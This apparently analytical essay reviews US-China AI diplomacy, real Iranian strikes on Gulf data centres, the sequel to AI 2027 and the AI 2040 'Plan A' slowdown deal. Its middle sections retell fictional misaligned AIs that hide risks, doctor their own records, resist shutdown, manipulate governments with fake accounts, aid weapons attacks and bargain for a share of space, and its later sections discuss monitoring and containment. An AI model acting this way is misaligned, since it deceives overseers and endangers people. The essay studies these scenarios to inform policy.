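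Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In China's account of the meeting, Xi proposed that the two countries work together against the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). But both presidents have rejected recent calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

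In *AI 2027*, China's fictional General Secretary is desperate for a pause, whereas Xi has asked for cooperation without a pause. The United States is ahead, but an American official pressed for the incident channel. This is consistent with the pattern in *AI 2027*, because a hotline doesn't reduce the leader's lead.

The September summit was Trump and Xi's second meeting of 2026, and they planned two more before the end of the year, at international summits in China and the United States. Three days after the September summit, Beijing called the AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent had announced the launch of the dialogue. Later that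 month, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad.

The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This would be sensible, because in both *AI 2027* and the sequel governments want verification long before they have a method they trust, and they could test equipment together without first agreeing on what to limit.

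Wider talks have produced even less on the control of advanced AI. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the leaders didn't mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI companies, which ministers had updated in May. China isn't a G7 member, so an agreement there wouldn't have included it anyway.

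Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the US and China. Andy Burnham called on nations on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. His government will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The promise of human control would be the hardest to verify. In the *AI 2027* scenario, human delegates attend a June 2028 summit and follow all the formalities while their AIs steer the talks, which an inspector could not detect by counting chips.

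## When the AI systems stir up the conflict themselves

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*, two misaligned AIs push countries towards a world war because it would improve their chance of taking over. When the war doesn't break out, they bargain for three-quarters of the universe instead.

### Why Agent-4 looks for an ally

The sequel changes two main assumptions. Three American companies are within a month of one another, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

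In the scenario, close competition mainly brings powerful AI to market sooner. By May 2027 the companies need revenue and investment to pay for more data centres, so they release agents that can do much of the world's remote work. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software in its medication dispensers. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely needed safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. According to its records, Neuro-2 had identified the risk but didn't report it to the engineers.

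Protests follow in several states. Congress makes the companies hand over model weights for national security tests and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%. When the press learns in October that Agent-4 may be scheming, the public and the government have already seen an AI kill people, so they react more strongly than in *AI 2027*.

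More companies also produce a wider variety of AIs. Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance of building an AI with the goals it intended. If the chances are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one company succeeds and a 97% chance that at least one fails, so the most likely result is a mixture of successes and failures. Real companies use similar methods, so they would be more likely to succeed or fail together. Steven, the sequel's author, describes a mixture in which Elaris Labs builds Elara-3, which is mostly aligned, and OpenBrain builds the misaligned Agent-4. He says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project.

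Agent-4 expects to be found out by its maker, OpenBrain, and wants compute and a powerful ally, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. Neither OpenBrain nor the hackers realise that it helped.

DeepCent's own AI, Deep-1, comes from an earlier theft and already runs most of the company's research. Its managers let it study Agent-4 and warn it to look out for American tricks. But Deep-1 is misaligned too. Each AI would like to cooperate for now and betray the other later. To prevent betrayal, they combine hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout DeepCent's systems, so that neither can seize power alone. Deep-1 learns so much from Agent-4 that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

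Washington knows nothing of this. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment, and in a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would take human researchers months to design. Elara-3 becomes confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has altered its own records, and it points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts can't be sure which AI is right. The White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and has Agent-4 shut down.

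Steven thinks an aligned AI has an advantage in such a contest because it doesn't have to maintain a false story, and because people will help it if they recognise that it is on their side. But a misaligned AI can use harmful methods and doesn't have to ask permission. In the tests, the truth helps Elara-3 only a little, because the judges understand the evidence less well than either AI.

The published results also make China more suspicious. Deep-2 helps Chinese experts interpret them, and most lean towards thinking that the Americans rejected Agent-4 because it refused to serve American ambitions. DeepCent stops using Agent-4 anyway, since Deep-2 is now nearly as capable. By then, copies of Agent-4 have reached computers elsewhere.

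### An offer to the rest of the world

By November the United States has fallen behind China. The President moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph. Elaris now spends 20% of its compute on alignment and control. Agent-4, now without a home in either country, publishes its own weights and writes to political leaders in several dozen other countries.

Agent-4 concedes that other governments have reason to distrust it, but tells them to trust the United States even less. It says the Americans will have a superintelligence within a year and could dominate everyone. A country that runs Agent-4, it argues, could keep up for a while, press Washington to stop, and switch the AI off if it misbehaved. It also tells some leaders that it could be useful to them personally.

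Much of this argument is true in the story. The United States has far more compute than the rest of the world combined and is racing to build superintelligence. Agent-4 lies about its own motives, but other countries already fear being left behind.

Washington threatens to expel the diplomats of any government that runs Agent-4 and to restrict its trade. It also makes a counteroffer, setting aside 15% of US AI compute for governments that let American inspectors into their large data centres. If American companies still had 70% of the world's compute, as they do in *AI 2027*, the fund would be about as large as China's share. The closest allies also get limited votes on the Oversight Committee. They and a number of other countries accept, but more than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil, Pakistan and Iran. The fund would leave them dependent on American goodwill, and Washington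 doesn't promise access to later models.

The inspections rely on a technique for recognising Agent-4 even when it tries to disguise itself. Steven is very unsure whether anyone would have such a technique by then. Without it, inspectors would have to check everything the data centres were running.

Agent-4 then makes itself harder to do without. It helps criminals, while crime falls sharply in countries whose governments use it for policing and cyber defence. With Deep-2, it runs tens of thousands of fake accounts that spread anti-American stories. More countries demand that the United States halt its AI development, and some threaten to bomb its data centres. As war begins to look likely, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and cruise missiles, and it hacks into other governments' weapons. It also works with terrorists on biological weapons. Neither AI manages to break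 into any country's nuclear command system.

### The drone attack and the bargain

Even with all these weapons, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight one another. Waiting would give them time to gather more weapons, but Elara-3 has more compute and would soon overtake them. They decide to escalate the crisis now, knowing they can probably still make a deal if the attempt fails.

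On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits a major Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack self-defence and promises more attacks until the Americans stop improving their AI. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The two AIs have spent weeks making such an attack more likely, but Steven doesn't say that either of them ordered it, and Iran has its own motive.

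The United States has just regained a narrow lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them not to, arguing that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as people do. This is a good reason to worry about the drones and missiles that the AIs control, but a weaker reason to expect a nuclear attack. Human leaders would still have to order one, although some of them take advice from these AIs. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further.

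Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't start a war large enough to cripple humanity's defences. They contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for a share of space. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50%, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts. The other two AIs tell their governments only about a treaty that will limit AI and that Consensus-1 will enforce. In later decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, whose leaders learn too late that their AIs had betrayed them.

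### Why the weaker side gets most of space

Steven says the two AIs get more than their strength warrants, because a war would be terrible by Elara-3's values and Elara-3, like the people it represents, prefers a small guaranteed share to a gamble. A simple calculation shows how strong these preferences would have to be.

Count all of space as 100. If a war did no damage, a 10% chance of winning it would be worth 10 to the two AIs, and Elara-3's 90% chance would be worth 90. Now let *c* be the harm a war would do by Elara-3's values, including the deaths and the risk of losing Earth, and *d* the harm by the values of the other two. Fighting is then worth 90 − *c* to Elara-3 and 10 − *d* to them. A deal saves *c* + *d* in total. If each side gets what fighting was worth to it plus half of this saving, the two AIs receive

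10 + (*c* − *d*)/2.

When a war would hurt both sides equally, *c* and *d* cancel out and the two AIs get 10%, exactly what their strength warrants. The power to destroy therefore gains a side nothing if it dreads the destruction as much as its opponent does. It gains when it cares less. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't mind the destruction at all, so that *d* is zero, the results are:

| Harm of a war to Elara-3's side (all of space = 100) | Most it would give up to avoid war | The two AIs' share if both sides gain equally |
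|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 40% | 25% |
| 65 | 75% | 42.5% |
| 130 | All of space | 75% |

An equal division of the benefits would give the two AIs 75% only if Elara-3 would rather lose all of space than fight. That preference isn't absurd, since most people care far more about those alive today than about distant galaxies. If Elara-3 believed that 75% was a final offer, a harm of 65 would be enough to make it accept.

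Elara-3's dislike of risk also favors a deal over war. Even if a war killed nobody, a guaranteed quarter of space would be better than a 90% chance of all of it for anyone who valued the quarter at more than 90% of the whole. Most people probably would, since few have plans that need more than a quarter.

Steven is right about the direction, but Elara-3 seems to bargain badly. Agent-4 and Deep-2 think on a huge scale and will take large risks, but they put the value of fighting at 10%, so a guaranteed 20% would still be twice as good. They also made that estimate before the crisis. American restraint has made the war they need less likely, and each week of talks would make Elara-3 stronger. But they know that delay hurts them, and they might attack if they thought Elara-3 was stalling. Steven gives no details of the negotiations.

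In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs strike a similar bargain, but they divide space according to strength, and the American one gets most of it. In the sequel, Agent-4 and Deep-2 still divide their joint share according to strength. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any country that runs Agent-4. Only Elara-3 gets less than a division by strength would give it.

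The deal could also have collapsed. Steven considers a takeover attempt and a world war plausible too, and can't say which outcome is more likely. Steven chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to work out, so the story is weak evidence of how often such a gamble would end well.

### Using an arms race instead of a war

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs also exploit the US–China rivalry, but they don't want a war. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and missile interceptors, and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises that weapons able to withstand all this will be ready within months, and the commanders put aside their doubts about letting machines act without human approval. The Chinese AIs are "making the same argument" in Beijing.

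The main text doesn't make clear how much of this is exaggerated. But the two countries' AIs have already agreed to support each other's interests against humans, so neither is giving honest advice about the other. By 2029 both countries have terrifying weapons, including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers. The AIs' warnings helped bring about the threat they described, so an official who checked them late enough would find them correct.

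This fear gets the AIs the special economic zones, which use most of their new capacity to build still more factories. A war would destroy much of that capacity. Once the AIs have enough power, they arrange a peace because they "didn't want to have to fight each other".

The AIs in the two stories want different things because their positions differ. Agent-5 has the trust of the American government and grows stronger each month, so it wants tension without war. Agent-4 in the sequel has lost its home and its rival will soon overtake it, so a war with a small chance of success is better for it than a peace in which it becomes irrelevant. A losing AI would therefore be more likely to want war than a winning one, which would have reason to keep the rivalry going but under control.

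In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a story published in February 2025 by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, an AI brings about an actual war between the United States and China. In the sequel, the attack on the data centre leads to threats and then a treaty, and in *AI 2027* the two countries only arm for a war. Clymer presents the story as a plausible nightmare rather than a prediction, so it isn't a competing estimate of how likely such a war is.

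### What readers doubted

Kokotajlo, who found the sequel a bit too optimistic, suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out. The first possibility is a serious problem for the ending, because by December the Americans are ahead again and increasingly confident in Elara-3. He also admitted that it was a flaw in *AI 2027* for Agent-4 to accept its shutdown so meekly. Before reading Steven's draft, he hadn't carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate after one was stolen.

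One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog thought Steven gave the public and the American government too much credit. The reader pointed to polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue, and to a survey in which 45% of people thought ChatGPT looked up its answers in a database. The reader thought that four deaths in a hospital would be forgotten within days, that it might take about 10,000 deaths to change public opinion, and that even then the government would probably choose the wrong policy.

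The number is a guess, but the objection matters because the plot depends on the government acting. If officials had ignored the leaked memo, OpenBrain would have kept using Agent-4. Agent-4 would still have had its ally in China, but much less reason to publish its weights and write to foreign leaders. The outcome would probably have been closer to the race ending. Competent oversight removes old dangers, but it also creates new ones by forcing Agent-4 into the open.

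Another reader wanted the scenario to name real companies. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta behave differently, so the story would depend on which of them led, and the order of the rest might matter too. This seems fair, especially since the sequel depends on which company succeeds at alignment. If the company with the least compute had been the most careful, the President might have merged the companies under the wrong one.

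### Iran's attacks on real data centres

Steven was writing at the start of 2026. Within a few months, Iran had attacked American data centres in the Emirates with drones. American and Israeli air strikes on Iran had started a war in February, and Iran fired back at Gulf countries that host American forces.

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, said drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the Emirates and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The attacks disrupted banks, payments and delivery apps. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that they are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

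Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces do use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. Kahn notes that outsiders don't know whether the attacks interrupted any of this work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts part of the blame on Washington for giving the centres a military use.

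Iran hit an AWS facility in Bahrain again on 1 April and started a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iranian state media called this a response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

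In September Amazon said it still couldn't restart several of the data centres that drones had hit in March (Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026)), and some customers have permanently lost data (Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a data centre offline, so an attacker doesn't have to hit the computers.

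| | The sequel, December 2027 | The first attacks, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Iran | Iran |
| Target | A major AI data centre in the Emirates | Two cloud data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain |
| Stated reason | To slow American AI progress | The centres' support for military and intelligence work |
| What came before | Weeks of manipulation by two AIs | American and Israeli air strikes on Iran |
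| American position | At peace with Iran; retaliates once and stops | Already at war with Iran |

Steven correctly imagined the attacker, the country and the kind of weapon, but not the motive. Iran attacked the real data centres because it was at war with the United States and thought they helped its enemy. The attacks make the physical side of the story more believable, but they also show that a government needs no encouragement from an AI to bomb a data centre. In a world with an Agent-4, investigators would find it hard to tell whether the AI had made any difference to such an attack. The real attacks are no guide to whether Washington would show restraint, because it was already bombing Iran.

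The closest real counterpart to the fictional target is Stargate UAE, the first part of an AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that appeared to show its location and warned that it could be next. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirates will probably spread most of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts around the country instead of building it all on one site. They are also considering air defences and underground halls. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned.

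Iran's latest threat is closer to the one in the sequel because it is conditional. In an interview published on 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would target American-owned data centres in the Middle East if Washington resumed military action (CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*). He predicted that this would cause an economic crisis in the United States worse than 1929's. Rezaei wants to deter another attack on Iran, whereas in the sequel Iran demands that the Americans stop improving their AI.

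## The proposed deal to delay superintelligence until 2040

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, people make the deal in 2029, before AI has automated programming. In *AI 2027* and its sequel, governments sign treaties only after their AIs have become too clever to control, and the AIs write most of the terms. The *Plan A* authors wrote their story to test the deal. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports their view that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

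Without the deal, AI automates programming in early 2030 and becomes superintelligent in early 2031, slightly later than the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests.

### From the 2028 election to 2040

Hamamoto summarises the scenario's yearly chapters, the most important of which are these:

| Year | Events in *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI Transparency Act, which changes little. |
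| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. |
| 2029 | The President proposes a deal and China accepts. They declare their chips, admit inspectors and pause all new training. Most of the world joins by the end of the year. |
| 2030 | AI research restarts under the agreed rules. |
| 2032 | Real GDP grows by about 50% in a year, and robot production takes off. |
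| 2034 | The world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, 3,000 times as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. |
| 2035 | AI matches top experts in every field, and governments stop making it more capable. |
| 2038–39 | Alignment becomes a mature science, and people begin to trust AIs. |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and a careful move to superintelligence begins. |

Between 2030 and 2035, regulators raise the permitted level of AI capability in every country at the same time. They stop at the level of top human experts because they think they can still contain such AIs without fully trusting them. Astral Codex Ten describes the AIs working in closed data centres, with outside connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment.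 If that work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

In the story, they succeed. Around 2040, governments give AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use them in a coup, while human leaders still make ordinary policy. Eventually people depend on AIs so much that they can no longer shut them all down.

### Why the two governments sign

American leaders in the story think they are losing control of events, but they also think that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The new President declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes joint rules. China's leaders are worried about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and about what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. An enforced tie would also suit them because they are losing the race.

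Under the deal, the United States gives up more than China. In Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, the US share of world compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. American companies also have to publish the algorithms that keep them ahead. China has to admit inspectors and give up any secret attempt to overtake the United States, but it gains chips, algorithms and time.

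Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is most likely to refuse the concessions that would attract Beijing, and that Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment. The objection is serious because American leaders in *AI 2027* turn down a deal whenever they are ahead. *AI 2040* avoids this problem by assuming that the President chooses wisely.

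As in *AI 2027*, China wants a deal because it is behind, but the American response is different. In the authors' short stories about other plans, talks fail because Washington won't let China verify American compliance, as Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. China's leaders also fare better under the deal. In both endings of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI deceives them and they lose either their power or their lives, but under the deal they are still making policy in 2040. China has less reason to steal American methods because they are public, so the authors expect it to try hiding chips instead.

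One reader in the AI Futures Project's launch thread objected that a deal might be good for China but bad for Xi Jinping and his circle, who would lose power as ordinary Chinese people grew rich. The reply was that losing the race would put them in much greater danger. That gives them a reason to accept a deal only if they expect to lose. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that China is perhaps eight months behind in AI but leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not think it needs rescuing. A co-author of the scenario answered that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. But China would then have less reason to want one, so the best time for an agreement may be when neither side is confident of winning.

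### Slower research, in the open

The first rule bans runaway intelligence explosions. Companies can still improve their models, but regulators steer them towards using more chips rather than inventing better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but has no way to withdraw an algorithm once people know how it works.

A project that broke this ban in secret might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond, and the danger grows as the world builds more chips. Davidson compares the chips to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would shorten like this:

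| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times as much | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times as much | 14 hours |

Inspectors who took three days to notice a violation would still have time to act in 2033, but not in 2040. Forethought doubts that anyone can build monitoring fast and reliable enough for 2040, especially if a cheater uses millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring.

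The second rule, open research, is meant to expose violations early. The blog Planned Obsolescence explains how much companies would have to reveal. Outsiders could see almost everything that a company's researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The model weights and customers' data would stay secret, and even the researchers couldn't access the weights directly. The blog is written by someone who works at METR, which assesses the risks of AI companies' models. At present METR has to justify each question to the companies in advance, and they can black out parts of the answers. Under the deal, rival researchers would have the knowledge and the motive to spot a violation.

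In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with an AI that learns on the job, and researchers around the world quickly notice. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators do, because safety tests on a model mean little if it can learn new skills afterwards. The two presidents "yell at each other" and finally agree to a ban.

A reader in the AI Futures Project's thread imagined a much slower response. An Indian company publishes a paper that leaves out an important detail, and its model seems subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and a backlog of unrelated complaints. By the time it raises the matter with India, other companies have probably copied the method, and the President doesn't hear of it for another two months. The reader thinks governments could at most halve the speed of progress this way and would do better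 to control chips, which are physical objects. Full access to the experiments would help more than a paper, but someone would still have to act on the findings.

Open research also makes it easier for a country that breaks the deal to catch up, because it could at once adopt all the algorithms that companies had published and governments had then banned. The AI Futures Project expects companies to spend less on inventing algorithms that they have to give away, and considers this an advantage. But according to a comment in the thread, Dean has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

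### More companies and more countries

Because progress is slow and the methods are public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The authors want this because they fear that a few chief executives, or one president, could otherwise control all the best AI.

Other countries join in 2029 through a body called the Consortium, but each still regulates its own companies. Astral Codex Ten calls them observers with less than a real vote, who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. The shares go mainly to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centres or make chips, such as France, India, South Korea and Taiwan.

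Spreading AI makes it harder for one country to dominate, but it also increases the number of projects that could cheat. Suppose each project has a 0.5% chance a year of secretly trying to start an intelligence explosion. The chance that at least one tries within ten years is about 10% with two projects and 63% with twenty. The deal would be safer with twenty only if transparency made each project much less likely to try, or much more likely to be caught.

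### Finding the chips

Inspection starts in 2029 with company records. At first, only companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents have to declare them, along with their suppliers. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company holding more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Sellers can't say where about 1% of the chips went. Satellite images help find half of these, and both governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest.

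The deal begins with a complete pause in training because the devices that monitor chips would take a year or two to develop. Data centres can keep running existing models while each side installs equipment at the other's sites to check that nobody is training a new one. Kokotajlo says the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

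If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's compute, 1% is 2.8 million, roughly as much as China's entire stock at the end of 2025. Alexander cites a more cautious estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 4.2 million untraced.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using these hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It puts the country's chance of developing AI at the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%. The project is more worried about the deal itself, and estimates a roughly 50% chance that it will dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040.

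### Data centres built to be destroyed

If the deal breaks down, the authors want both countries to lose the chips they have built since signing it, so that they return to roughly where they were in 2029. They call this "mutually assured compute destruction". Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to sabotage data centres that their rivals are trying to protect, but under this deal each country would agree in advance to leave its own exposed.

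Each country could disable the other's AI computers in two ways. New chips could stop working unless the rival keeps sending them an encrypted message. The countries would also build new data centres where the other side could easily reach them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. China could then destroy the American computers without attacking the United States or killing many people. Older chips would stay in storage at home.

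In terms of the rule for preventive attacks (*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*), this arrangement makes an attack much more likely to succeed, but also very damaging to the attacker, because the other side will destroy its data centres in return. Davidson adds that both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the cheat could soon rebuild. That would mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides to stop a danger that some leaders might not believe in.

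China would have another reason to hesitate to retaliate if America cheated. Under the deal, the United States has a little under twice as much compute as China in 2040. If retaliation destroyed both sides' new chips, the United States would have ten times as much. A Chinese leader who thought China could still win the race would do better to join it than to retaliate. Davidson therefore thinks the threat of retaliation works only while both governments are convinced that a fast intelligence explosion could end in an AI takeover. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the chips automatically, but people would then have to trust AIs with that decision years earlier than they do in the scenario.

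In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author added that a nuclear launch shows up on radar, whereas identifying a violation of this deal might depend on the judgement of experts who disagree. A government might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for instance if its economy relied less on AI chips than its rival's.

The destruction would not fully restore the situation of 2029. Everyone would still know the algorithms published since then, and China would probably have caught up in chip design. Davidson worries that China's industrial strength might then let it win a second race.

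### An economy that doubles every year

Kokotajlo says the economy might double every year under the deal, and that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. In the version of the scenario that Hamamoto read in October 2026, the employment rate is 52% in 2033 and 17% in 2038. A rise from 8% to 17% would make little sense, so these figures probably come from different versions of the text, which the authors were still revising in late September.

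Governments agree to let the world economy at most double each year, but its average growth is slower. In a footnote quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, the economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. Doubling every year for a decade would make it more than 1,000 times as large.

Fees on chips and robots pay for a dividend to every adult American, which rises from $45,000 a year in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. (In the version published in July, it was $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.) People in other countries receive on average $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors don't consider this gap fair and call it a concession to political reality.

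James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% economic growth in a year. If he is right, the dividends would be far smaller, but the deal might be safer because a slower-growing economy would build fewer chips for anyone breaking the deal to use.

### The plans the authors rank lower

The scenario also sketches what happens if the President chooses differently in 2029. Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out, and five of the authors estimated how likely each plan is. The takeoff is the time between AI that automates programming and AI that could take over the world.

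| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate American companies only | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
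| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

In Plan B, the President merges the American AI laboratories into one project under his own control and offers AI to countries that cooperate. Other governments ask how they can check what the United States is doing, but Washington refuses to admit inspectors. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the President has to choose between handing control to the AIs and risking war. The authors have mixed feelings about this plan because it might gain more time than Plan C, but a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

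Plan C leads to something like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under this plan at about 70%, while their co-author Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. The authors reject Plan D because they expect companies to lose control of their AI, and because it risks dictatorship and world war.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, and the estimates come from people who recommend Plan A. But Plan A's ranking above the race doesn't depend on one person's pessimism. Greenblatt gives the race a 45% chance of ending in a takeover, while the authors' estimates for Plan A range from 19% to 30%. Greenblatt (2025), in an earlier version of this scheme, put the risk of a takeover at only 7% for a ten-year slowdown with strong international cooperation.

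The authors think Plan S, a complete halt, might be better than Plan A, but they rank it lower because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade and produce less progress on alignment. One reader in the launch thread suggested making the halt last by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the halt then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One author agreed that this could be at least as good as Plan A, but feared that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world that had given up its computers.

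Davidson leans towards an alternative in which countries stop building AI chips and let algorithms improve slowly. This would avoid a buildup of chips that could fuel rapid AI progress. Governments could allow more chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. The disadvantage is that better algorithms are easier to leak and may produce AIs whose reasoning people can't read. The authors take a similar proposal seriously, and Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

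### Who decides and who watches

The deal doesn't set out how the countries would settle disputes. In the example from 2031, the two presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. More generally, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, and the views of powerful countries count for more. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements usually set a procedure for settling disputes instead, and that no government would expose its economy to a rival without one. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated this and would welcome a better system, but that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true, but countries would also be less willing to sign an arrangement without a procedure.

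The essay also objects to the power that inspection gives governments. By the scenario's figures, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide are allowed to serve customers with a firm promise not to keep their data, or one in 600,000 of the chips in use in 2034. Another 100 million are allowed to offer weaker privacy. If most business and politics passed through AI by then, governments could read nearly all of it, and the deal has no strong safeguard to stop them.

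The scenario's author answered that surveillance would be worse under every other plan except a complete halt, because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. The deal would also still work with much more private use, which is a good reason to loosen the limits but doesn't explain why the authors chose such strict ones.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence to private companies. The reader thought the government might take over the companies instead, which would be popular and which American law might already allow. Plan A assumes that the companies stay private, but Plan B includes something close to a takeover.

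### The cost of waiting

Alexander argues that the deal shouldn't last too long, because arms-control agreements tend to collapse, hidden projects will succeed given enough time, and better technology will eventually make dangerous AI cheap to build. A longer delay would also prolong risks that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and pandemics. But he thinks even the slow path would bring cures for cancer by 2035.

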